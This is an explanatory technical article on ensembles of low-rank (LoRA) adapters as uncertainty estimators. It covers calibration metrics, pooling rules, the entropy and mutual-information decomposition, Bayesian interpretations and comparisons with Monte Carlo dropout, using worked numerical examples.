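# Ensembles of Fine-Tuned Adapters as Uncertainty Estimators

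## What is an ensemble of fine-tuned adapters, and when is its confidence calibrated?

An ensemble of fine-tuned adapters, or adapter ensemble, is a group of neural networks that share one large pretrained model and differ only in small sets of added weights, called adapters. Each member trains separately on the same task. To answer a question, the user runs every member, averages the probabilities the members give to each possible answer, and treats disagreement as a warning that the answer may be wrong. People use the method with language models, image classifiers and reward models, which score the outputs of other models.

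Adapter ensembles address overconfidence in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on examples of one task, which are often few, and usually passes over them many times. The resulting model tends to be overconfident, meaning that its stated probabilities are higher than the share of answers it gets right, and it gives many of its wrong answers with near-certainty. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) links this to overfitting on small datasets, and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still describes task-specific fine-tuning as "notoriously plagued by overconfidence". Pretraining with a single pass over a very large dataset often produces well-calibrated models, as *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) notes, but they tend to lose that calibration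 when fine-tuning makes repeated passes over a smaller dataset.

The reason lies in how a model states a probability. For each possible answer the network computes a score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K possible answers into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model predicts the answer with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the logits for options a to d are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the softmax gives 61% to a, 22% to b and 8% to each of the others. If a is the right answer, the usual training loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is 0.49. Doubling every logit keeps a on top but raises its probability to 85% and lowers the loss to 0.16, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo,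 Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe this effect late in training, when a network already classifies almost all its training examples correctly but higher confidence still lowers the loss. But on a new question with the same original logits where b is right, doubling them raises the loss from 1.49 to 2.16.

### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed estimating uncertainty with ensembles of neural networks, which had long been used to raise accuracy. The leading approach at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each, and is slower to train and harder to implement. The proposed method trains several networks independently, five by default, and takes the unweighted average of their predicted probabilities.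 Each network is trained on a loss that rewards probabilities close to the true ones, optionally with slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs added to smooth the predictions. In later papers, "deep ensemble" mostly means just the independent training and the averaging.

The members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture and train on the same data, but each has a different seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices (here, the initial weights and the order of the examples). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues considered also giving each member its own random resample of the training set, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data. They found that different seeds made the members vary enough without resampling. Training makes the members' predictions similar on familiar inputs but doesn't constrain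 them far from the training data, so their disagreement gives information about where the model lacks knowledge.

An ensemble of full copies works well for small networks but badly for large ones, because each added copy needs more storage and memory. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) reports that one copy of LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion weights, takes up 25 GB on disk and takes about six seconds to load onto a graphics processor. Five fully fine-tuned copies would take up 125 GB. Gleave and Irving (2022) and Sun and colleagues (2022) built ensembles of fully fine-tuned language models, but according to Wang and colleagues, the resources needed for the copies limited both groups to GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights.

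### Low-rank adapters

The way around this came from work with another aim. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to adapt one language model to many tasks without storing a full copy for each. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + αBA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r, the inner dimension that B and A share, is far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the correction. Hu and colleagues multiply BA by α/r, while Wang and colleagues multiply it by α alone, so the same quoted α can mean different multipliers in different papers.

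For example, the 13-billion-weight model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) has 40 layers and an internal width of 5,120. A square matrix of that width has 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 5,120 × 8 = 40,960 entries each, or 81,920 together, 1/320 as many as the original matrix. Adapting two such matrices in each layer takes about 6.55 million trainable weights.

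At the start of training, A holds small random numbers and B holds zeros, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model is an exact copy of the pretrained one. An adapter responds to an input only along the r directions given by the rows of A. The first training step changes only B, because the gradient for A is multiplied by B, which is zero. Two members with different seeds therefore begin by correcting the model along different directions.

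Hu and colleagues calculated that storing versions of GPT-3, a 350 GB model, adapted to a hundred different tasks would take about 354 GB in all, against 35 TB for a hundred full copies. An adapter ensemble saves storage in the same way, but trains all its adapters on one task. With a single LoRA adapter, the user can add αBA to W₀ once and run the result with no extra computation. An ensemble loses this advantage because its members have to stay separate, and each needs its own pass through the model.

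### The recipe of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13b on multiple-choice questions by adding rank-8 adapters (α = 32) to the query and value matrices of every attention layer. An attention layer updates the representation of each word using information from the words before it. The query matrix helps determine how much each earlier word counts, and the value matrix determines what information the layer takes from it. Each adapter has about 6 million trainable weights, takes up about 30 MB on disk and loads in a tenth of a second. Five adapters add 150 MB to the shared model's 25 GB.

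To train each member, Wang and colleagues drew A at random, set B to zero, shuffled the training questions, and trained A and B for 20 epochs (passes over the data) at a fixed step size of 0.00005. They used a different seed for each member. Most of the experiments used five members. To study ensemble size, they trained 20 and drew smaller groups from them at random.

A language model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary, not only over the letters that label the options. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the probabilities of the valid letters and divided them by their sum. The six datasets, with questions on everyday reasoning, school science and academic subjects, differ widely in size:

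| Dataset | Training questions | Validation questions | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 1,221 | 5 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 500 | 4 |
| ARC-easy | 2,249 | 2,375 | 4 |
| ARC-challenge | 1,119 | 1,172 | 4 |
| MMLU STEM | 411 | 3,018 | 4 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 3,077 | 4 |

On the two MMLU subsets the model sees about 400 questions 20 times each, which is the situation in which overconfidence is most likely.

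Wang and colleagues tested one version of the ensemble with default settings and three with different forms of regularisation, which limits how far training can move the model. The first form penalises predictions that differ from those of the pretrained model. The second stops training after one, two or three epochs. The third is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They applied it only to B, at strengths from 100 to 1,000, far above the default of 0.01. At their step size, a strength of 1,000 shrinks B by 5% at every step, so a direction in B persists only if gradients from the training data keep reinforcing it.

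Their baselines were the average single member, the pretrained model with three worked examples in its prompt, and an ensemble in which only the last layer is trained. They also compared against Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), which trains one adapter and averages several passes with randomly chosen units switched off. They tested some models on questions from a dataset other than the one used to train them. Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, built the same kind of ensemble on image classifiers, with adapters on all four attention matrices instead of two.

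### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Nobody can check this for a single answer, so every test of calibration uses groups of answers. A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones fall below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin.

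The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For n predictions in bins B₁ to B_M,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in the bin, acc their accuracy and conf their average confidence. Take ten invented predictions in bins of width 0.2, with the two lowest bins empty:

| Confidences in the bin | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Share of predictions | Contribution |
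|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.96 | 3 of 5 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.50 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.18 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.29. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is 96% confident but right 60% of the time.

The bottom bin is unreliable because it holds only two predictions, both made at about even odds and both right. A perfectly calibrated model would get both right one time in four and both wrong one time in four, so half the time it would show a gap of 0.50 by chance. ECE counts gaps in either direction as error, so bins with few predictions push it upwards. Wide bins push it downwards, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. With a single bin for all ten predictions, the average confidence is 0.79, the accuracy is 0.70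 and the ECE is only 0.09. ECE values are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different bins or test sets of very different sizes.

A useless model can also have a low ECE. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that ignores the question and gives each option 25% has 25% confidence and 25% accuracy, so its ECE is zero. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) gives this as a reason not to optimise ECE directly.

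Two other measures do not have this weakness. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. This is the training loss from the earlier example, averaged over a test set, though some papers report the sum. The Brier score squares the difference between each option's probability and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, and adds up the squares. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also divide by the number of options, so their Brier scores on four-option questions are a quarter of the size. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

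We can compare the guesser with a hypothetical model that is right 80% of the time and always 90% confident in its answer. It spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining options, and when it is wrong, each of those options is equally likely to be correct. The last row shows the same model with its confidence corrected to 80%.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
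| Guesser | 25% | 25% | 0 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Overconfident model | 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Same model, corrected | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

The guesser beats the overconfident model on ECE and ties with the corrected one, but it comes last by a wide margin on NLL and the Brier score. Berta and colleagues explain the difference by splitting any proper score into calibration error, which adjusting the probabilities can remove, and refinement error, which remains because the model cannot tell the answers apart any better. Only about 0.04 of the overconfident model's NLL of 0.76 is calibration error. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, uses a related split of the Brier score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the question itself, which for the overconfident model is 0.01 − 0.40 + 0.75. The guesser has no miscalibration and no discrimination,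 so its Brier score is 0.75. A better NLL may thus reflect better answers rather than better confidence, and ECE alone does not show whether the predictions became more useful.

A few very confident errors can dominate a model's average NLL while barely changing its average Brier score. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 has an NLL of 6.9 on that question, and NLL grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Brier score for one question never exceeds 2.

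The correction in the last row of the table is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks. It divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The order of the options doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. In the invented case T is about 1.33, and a T of 2 would exactly undo the doubling of logits in the earlier example. Practitioners choose T to minimise NLL on held-out questions. Minimising ECE would be unsuitable because a very large T turns any model into the guesser.

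Temperature scaling takes almost no compute, so any claim that an ensemble improves calibration has to be tested against it. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, while averaging lowers confidence only where members disagree. If all five members give 90% to option a, the pooled confidence is 90%, even if a is wrong. If three give 90% to a and two give 90% to b, with the remainder spread evenly as before, it is 55%. The pooled confidence is calibrated only when disagreement lowers it by the right amount, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that the settings that affect disagreement, including the learning rate and weight decay, are usually chosen for other reasons.

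## How are the members' predictions combined, and what does their disagreement measure?

Wang and colleagues average their members' probabilities, which is the usual way to combine an ensemble and goes by the name of arithmetic pooling. The main alternative, geometric pooling, averages log probabilities and rescales the result so that it sums to one. If pₛ(y) is the probability that member s gives to answer y, the pooled predictions of S members are

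arithmetic: p_A(y) = (1/S) Σₛ pₛ(y)

geometric: p_G(y) = (1/Z) exp[(1/S) Σₛ log pₛ(y)]

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible answers. Averaging the members' logits and applying the softmax once gives the same result as geometric pooling.

The two rules differ most when one member is confident and the other is unsure. Suppose one member gives option a a probability of 0.99 over option b, and the other gives each option 0.50. The arithmetic pool gives option a 0.745. The geometric pool takes the geometric mean for each option, √(0.99 × 0.50) = 0.704 for a and √(0.01 × 0.50) = 0.071 for b, and divides both by their sum, Z = 0.774. Option a then gets about 0.909, which is much closer to the confident member's 0.99.

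With geometric pooling, one member can also outweigh the rest. If four members give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a fifth gives it one in a million, the arithmetic pool gives it 0.72 and the geometric pool gives it 0.27. An arithmetic pool of five gives each answer at least a fifth of the highest probability any member gives it, so its NLL on a question is at most log 5, or 1.61, above the best member's.

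### Pooling and the average member's loss

Under either rule, the NLL of the pool on a question is never higher than the average NLL of its members. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the difference between the two the spread. For arithmetic pooling, the guarantee follows from the shape of the function −log p, which is convex: its value at an average of several probabilities is at most the average of its values at each of them. For geometric pooling, taking minus the logarithm of the formula above gives

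−log p_G(y) = (1/S) Σₛ [−log pₛ(y)] + log Z

A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the arithmetic means sum to one over all answers. Z is therefore at most one, so the spread, which equals −log Z, is never negative. The losses for the members at 0.99 and 0.50 are as follows.

| Right answer | Average member's NLL | Arithmetic pool's NLL | Arithmetic spread | Geometric pool's NLL | Geometric spread |
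|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.352 | 0.294 | 0.06 | 0.096 | 0.26 |
| b | 2.649 | 1.366 | 1.28 | 2.393 | 0.26 |

Arithmetic pooling helps little if the confident member is right and a lot if that member is wrong. The geometric spread is the same in both rows because Z depends only on the predictions, so a user can compute the spread for a new question without knowing the answer.

The guarantee is relative to the average member, so the best member may still beat the pool. It also does not extend to accuracy. If two members assign the right answer a probability of 0.51 in a two-way choice and a third assigns it 0.05, two of the three are right, but the arithmetic pool assigns it only 0.36 and is wrong. The pool's NLL is still lower, at 1.03 compared with an average of 1.45 for the members.

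### Splitting entropy into two parts

The other common way to measure disagreement starts from entropy, which describes how evenly a prediction spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of log K when K answers are equally likely. For two answers, the maximum is 0.693 nats.

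High entropy can have two causes. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, illustrate the first with the prompt "The color of the sky is". This uncertainty is aleatoric, because several colours are reasonable continuations and more training data wouldn't settle which one comes next. Their other prompt is "Large language models are", given to a model whose training text predates the term. This uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from missing knowledge that more data could supply. A single model's entropy doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but an ensemble offers a way to try.

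Since p_A is the average of the members' predictions, its entropy is

H(p_A) = −(1/S) Σₛ Σ_y pₛ(y) log p_A(y)

Adding and subtracting log pₛ(y) inside the sum splits this into

H(p_A) = (1/S) Σₛ H(pₛ) + (1/S) Σₛ Σ_y pₛ(y) log[pₛ(y) / p_A(y)]

The first term is the mean entropy of the members. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the members to the pool, which measures how far the members' predictions are from the pooled one. It is zero when all members agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose we draw a member at random and then draw an answer from its prediction. The second term also equals the mutual information between the answer and the member, which is how much we learn about the answer, on average, from knowing the member. Many papers call this term BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, after a method for choosing which examples to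 label.

The standard reading takes mean member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Four pairs of members in a two-way choice show how the split works:

| Probabilities given to a | Entropy of the pool | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.568 | 0.375 | 0.193 |
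| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same pooled prediction, 50/50, and so the same total entropy. In the first pair, both members predict 50/50, so all the entropy counts as aleatoric. In the second, the members are fairly confident in opposite answers, so more than half of the entropy counts as epistemic.

Balabanov and Linander computed the pool's entropy and the mutual information for adapters on Mistral-7b, a language model with 7 billion weights. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same two measures, computed from the first token of the answer, for its baseline ensemble of five adapters. It also uses the variance, across the adapters, of the probability each one gives to its most likely token.

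The mutual information of an ensemble with S members can't exceed log S, so two members can reach at most 0.693 nats and five at most 1.61. Smaller ensembles also tend to have lower mutual information on ordinary questions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the mutual information by S/(S − 1), which doubles it for two members and adds a quarter for five. The correction would be nearly right if members were independent draws from one population and made similar predictions, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that real ensembles generally don't meet the first condition.

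### How spread differs from BALD

The two measures of disagreement are nearly equal when the members' predictions are similar. If two members predict 0.55 and 0.45, BALD and the geometric spread are both about 0.005. If they predict 0.90 and 0.10, BALD is 0.368, while the spread is 0.511 under either pooling rule.

According to Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the arithmetic pool's loss is lower than the average member's by the spread, and its entropy is higher by BALD. The spread and BALD differ because loss depends on which answers are correct, whereas entropy depends only on what the members predict. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) introduced a related quantity, reverse mutual information, which averages the KL divergence in the opposite direction from BALD, from the pool to the members. It equals the arithmetic spread we would expect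 if the correct answers occurred with exactly the pool's probabilities.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer spread because of its place in the model's total error. Some loss is irreducible, because even a perfect predictor can't foresee a random continuation. For a calibrated model, they identify the rest with epistemic uncertainty. The average member's loss then has three parts:

average member's loss = irreducible loss + spread + remaining reducible loss of the pool

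Spread measures the part of the members' epistemic uncertainty that combining them removes. The ensemble cannot detect the remaining part, which consists of mistakes that all members share, including those that no model of that size and design could avoid. The BALD decomposition does not separate this shared ignorance from genuine noise, and counts both in mean member entropy.

### Pooling generated text

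For a multiple-choice question, each member assigns a probability to each option. A written answer is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. We can average the members' probabilities at each token and multiply the averages, or multiply each member's token probabilities and average the resulting probabilities of the whole answer.

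The choice matters when members make different but internally consistent predictions. Suppose two members predict a date. One gives 90% to "3" as the day and 90% to "May" as the month, and the other gives 90% to "7" and 90% to "June". Each gives the remaining 10% to the other member's choice, and neither changes its month prediction according to the day.

| Answer | First member | Second member | Average of whole answers | Token-level average |
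|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 7 June | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 3 June | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 7 May | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Token-level averaging gives the mixed dates as much probability as each member's most probable date. Averaging whole answers avoids this because it reweights the members after each token. After "3", the first member has nine times the weight of the second, so "May" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

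Whole-answer averaging is the version consistent with the theory, but token-level averaging worked slightly better for Malinin and Gales. They trained ten translation models and six speech recognisers from different random starts. On English-to-German translation, token-level averaging scored 30.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, against 29.9 for whole-answer averaging and 28.8 for a single model. On noisier English speech, the error rate was 11.3% for token-level averaging, 12.6% for whole-answer averaging and 14.7% for a single model. They suggest that token-level averaging suits the usual search procedure, which also builds its output one token at a time.

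Computing exact entropy or mutual information over whole answers is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. Malinin and Gales therefore compute token-level values along a few generated sequences, add them up and divide by the length, since longer sequences would otherwise look more uncertain. The entropy estimate approaches the exact value as the number of sampled sequences grows, but the mutual information estimate doesn't, because the exact value requires separate samples from each member. The estimate of reverse mutual information does converge, since it needs only samples from the pool.

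Averaging over a long answer can also hide disagreement that is concentrated in a few tokens. If 7 tokens out of 100 have a mutual information of 0.3 and the others 0.001, the average is only 0.02. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, had this problem when five adapters wrote programs to search for better solutions to mathematical problems. Most tokens in a program are brackets, indentation and keywords, on which all adapters agree. They averaged mutual information over only the 7% of tokens where it was highest, a share they describe as a heuristic choice.

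### Comparing meanings

Token-level measures can also register disagreement between answers that mean the same thing but use different words. Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping answers by meaning before computing the entropy. *CoE* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which two answers belong to the same group if each logically implies the other, and a group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities. Semantic entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing.

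For one model, semantic entropy measures consistency between repeated answers, so a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, give an example in which Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that differed in form but shared one error, so its semantic entropy was zero. To address this, they average the models' probabilities for each meaning and take the entropy of the result. The decomposition is the same as before, but over meanings instead of words. The total is the models' mean semantic entropy plus their disagreement. If one model puts all its probability on one wrong behaviour and another model puts it all on a different one, the total is 0.693 nats, all of it disagreement.

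Wei and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B each write six programs per problem and looked at the problems where at least three of the six were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved identically in 49% of these problems for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. When they combined three programs from each model, the share fell to 6%. But these models come from different developers and were pretrained separately, so adapters on one pretrained model may share many more errors than these two models do.

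*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) applies semantic entropy to five adapters that differ only in their seeds. Each adapter produces one answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, and the semantic entropy of the five answers is the estimate of missing knowledge. This takes little compute, but the estimate is coarse because five answers can split in only seven ways. A four-to-one split gives 0.50, and a three-to-two split gives 0.67. The method also discards the uncertainty within each adapter's own distribution. If all five adapters assign two answers about equal probability, tiny differences could produce a three-to-two split, which would count as missing knowledge although the full distributions hardly disagree.

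### Does disagreement measure missing knowledge?

The last pair in the entropy table, with both members at 0.99, has a mutual information of zero whether a is right or wrong. If a is wrong, neither the disagreement nor the total entropy indicates the error.

Agreement can also come from how the members were trained. In pilot runs by Riaz and colleagues, all five adapters learned from the same generated programs and the same rewards. Within two or three passes, they responded to the same directions in the input, and their disagreement score fell below 0.001. The adapters now behaved almost identically, so low disagreement no longer indicated low uncertainty about the problem.

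The aleatoric term is just as hard to interpret. Two members may both predict 50/50 because the question is about a fair coin, or because neither has learned the answer to a factual question. The decomposition gives 0.693 nats of aleatoric uncertainty in both cases, although more training data could remove it in the second. Balabanov and Linander partly accept this result. They expect a language model to show high aleatoric uncertainty about the square root of 123,456,789, which has a definite value, because they regard the difficulty as a limit of the architecture. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) conclude in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the split is a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the type of model and the information it receives.

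Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that even when members disagree, mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. They consider a learner that knows nothing about the probability of answer a and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its epistemic uncertainty should be as high as possible, which for two answers is 1 bit, but the decomposition gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information reaches 1 bit only if a learner puts half of its belief on answer a being certain and half on answer b being certain. That learner knows more, because it has ruled out every probability in between.

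Mutual information depends on where the predictions lie as well as how far apart they are. It is 0.020 nats for two members that predict 0.40 and 0.60, but 0.062 nats for two that predict 0.79 and 0.99, although the gap is the same. A single threshold on mutual information therefore corresponds to different gaps at different levels of confidence.

Experiments by Wimmer and colleagues found similar problems in practice. They trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and compared them with a less computationally demanding method that approximates the uncertainty around one trained network. As they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the images, the noise in the data stayed the same, so the aleatoric estimate should not have fallen. It fell in three of four cases, which suggests that it had included uncertainty due to missing knowledge. When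 they reduced the resolution of the images until accuracy collapsed, the aleatoric estimate rose as expected, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low. Total entropy followed the expected pattern more closely than either component.

Disagreement is still useful as a warning despite these objections, because a high value shows that equally well-trained models give incompatible answers. A low value is weaker evidence, because the members can make similar predictions whether or not they have learned the answer. Total entropy may be the better signal for catching errors of any kind. When Malinin and Gales ranked translations and transcriptions by how likely they were to be poor, measures of total uncertainty did better than measures of disagreement.

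### Are the members samples from a Bayesian posterior?

The usual justification for reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the weights w and updates it with the training data D to get a posterior, p(w | D). It then averages the predictions of all possible weights, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

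If an ensemble's members were random draws from the posterior, arithmetic pooling would approximate this integral, and mutual information would estimate how much the answer depends on the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

Balabanov and Linander work out this interpretation for adapters. Their prior is a normal distribution centred on the pretrained weights, and they approximate the posterior with a set of sharp peaks, one at each member's weights. Training a member then means minimising the usual loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖BA‖², where a larger λ keeps the weights closer to the pretrained ones. The weight decay that Wang and colleagues used shrinks only B rather than the whole correction BA, so it doesn't correspond exactly to this prior.

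But training optimizes the weights to fit the data rather than sampling them in proportion to their posterior probability. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes the result as replacing the true posterior with an average of point masses at local peaks. Researchers disagree about whether that replacement is good enough.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that an ensemble often approximates the Bayesian average well, because the goal is to estimate an integral over the weights accurately, which doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. Two sets of weights that make the same predictions add little to the average, even if both are probable. Members in different basins (separate regions of low loss) are more likely to make different predictions, so they cover more of the integral. On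 a small regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov compared 50 separately trained networks with a near-exact posterior from 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method. The ensemble came closer to this reference than variational inference, a standard Bayesian approximation that stayed within one basin and was far too confident between clusters of data. Adding members improved the ensemble, but drawing more samples from the variational approximation hardly helped. The argument depends on the members reaching different basins, which is less certain for adapters that all start from the same pretrained weights.

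D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, reply that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that members will find different solutions or disagree by the right amount. Members differ only because of their random starts, the noise from training on small batches, and the number of separate optima available. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads in three of four tosses, every member trained to fit the data gives heads a probability of 0.75, so their disagreement is zero. A Bayesian who began with all biases equally likely would still have a standard deviation of 0.18 around a mean of 0.67. D'Angelo and Fortuin add a training term that pushes members apart, and prove that with infinitely many members the result converges to the true posterior. In their regression test, ordinary ensembles understated the uncertainty between clusters of data.

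The two regression results are compatible. Wilson and Izmailov show that an ensemble can beat a common approximation, and D'Angelo and Fortuin show that it can still fall short of the exact posterior. Neither tested adapters on a language model, for which nobody has an exact posterior to compare with.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) offers a different defence. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance. If the prior can take any form, the one that best explains the data puts all its probability on weights that fit the data as well as possible. These weights all fit equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit therefore performs exact Bayesian averaging under such a prior.

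The proof has strong conditions, including that members fit the training data as well as possible. Early stopping and weight penalties, both common for adapters, prevent this. More importantly, any distribution over the best-fitting weights satisfies the theorem, even one that puts all its probability on a single point. Five identical members would therefore satisfy it as well as five different ones, so the theorem can justify averaging the members' predictions but doesn't show that the amount of disagreement is right.

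## Why do separately trained models disagree more than dropout samples of one model?

Training several models is one way to get predictions that differ. Monte Carlo dropout gets them from a single training run, so if it worked equally well, there would be little reason to train five or ten adapters.

### How MC dropout works

Dropout began as a way to limit overfitting. For each training example, it randomly picks a share of the network's units, say 10%, and sets their outputs to zero. The pattern of kept and dropped units is called a mask. After training, the user normally runs the full network, with its weights scaled down to make up for the extra active units. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping the masks at test time. The user runs the network on a new input several times, each with a different random mask, and averages the predictions.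 The variation between the predictions measures uncertainty.

In one test, networks were trained on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa, Hawaii, then used to make predictions far beyond the data. With dropout off, the network confidently predicted an implausible value. With dropout on, the prediction was still implausible, but it varied enough between passes to show that the network was uncertain.

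The theoretical case for the method rests on variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Gal and Ghahramani write the weights of a layer as

W = M diag(z)

where M holds the trained weights and z is the mask, a random vector of zeros and ones. Drawing z at random makes W random too, so a network with dropout defines a distribution q(W). Up to a constant, the KL divergence from q to the posterior is

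−E_q[log p(Y | X, W)] + KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

for training inputs X, training answers Y and a prior p(W). The first term is the training loss averaged over masks, and dropout training estimates it with one random mask per example. The second term keeps q close to the prior, and it reduces approximately to weight decay on M. Ordinary dropout training with weight decay therefore already minimises this objective. The underlying Bayesian model is a deep Gaussian process, which places a probability distribution over functions.

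### Why the samples stay alike

Every dropout mask produces its weights from the same matrix M. Gal and Ghahramani call q, the distribution over these weights, "highly multimodal" because each mask gives a different set of weights and a layer with 1,024 units has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible masks. But at a dropout rate of 10%, two random masks both keep 81% of the units on average and differ on 18%.

Training also makes the masked networks more similar, since they all have to fit the training examples with shared weights, and training one changes the others. Ensemble members have to fit the same examples, but each has its own trained weights. With dropout, a unit also can't rely heavily on any one other unit, because that unit is dropped a tenth of the time.

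The variation between passes depends partly on the dropout rate, which the user usually sets by hand. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating every example in the training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. For the earlier coin, the Bayesian's standard deviation falls from 0.18 after three heads in four tosses to 0.007 after 3,000 heads in 4,000, so dropout would give the same distribution in two cases where the Bayesian's uncertainty differs. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) credits Osband's 2016 work with the underlying objection that the dropout posterior doesn't concentrate as data accumulate.

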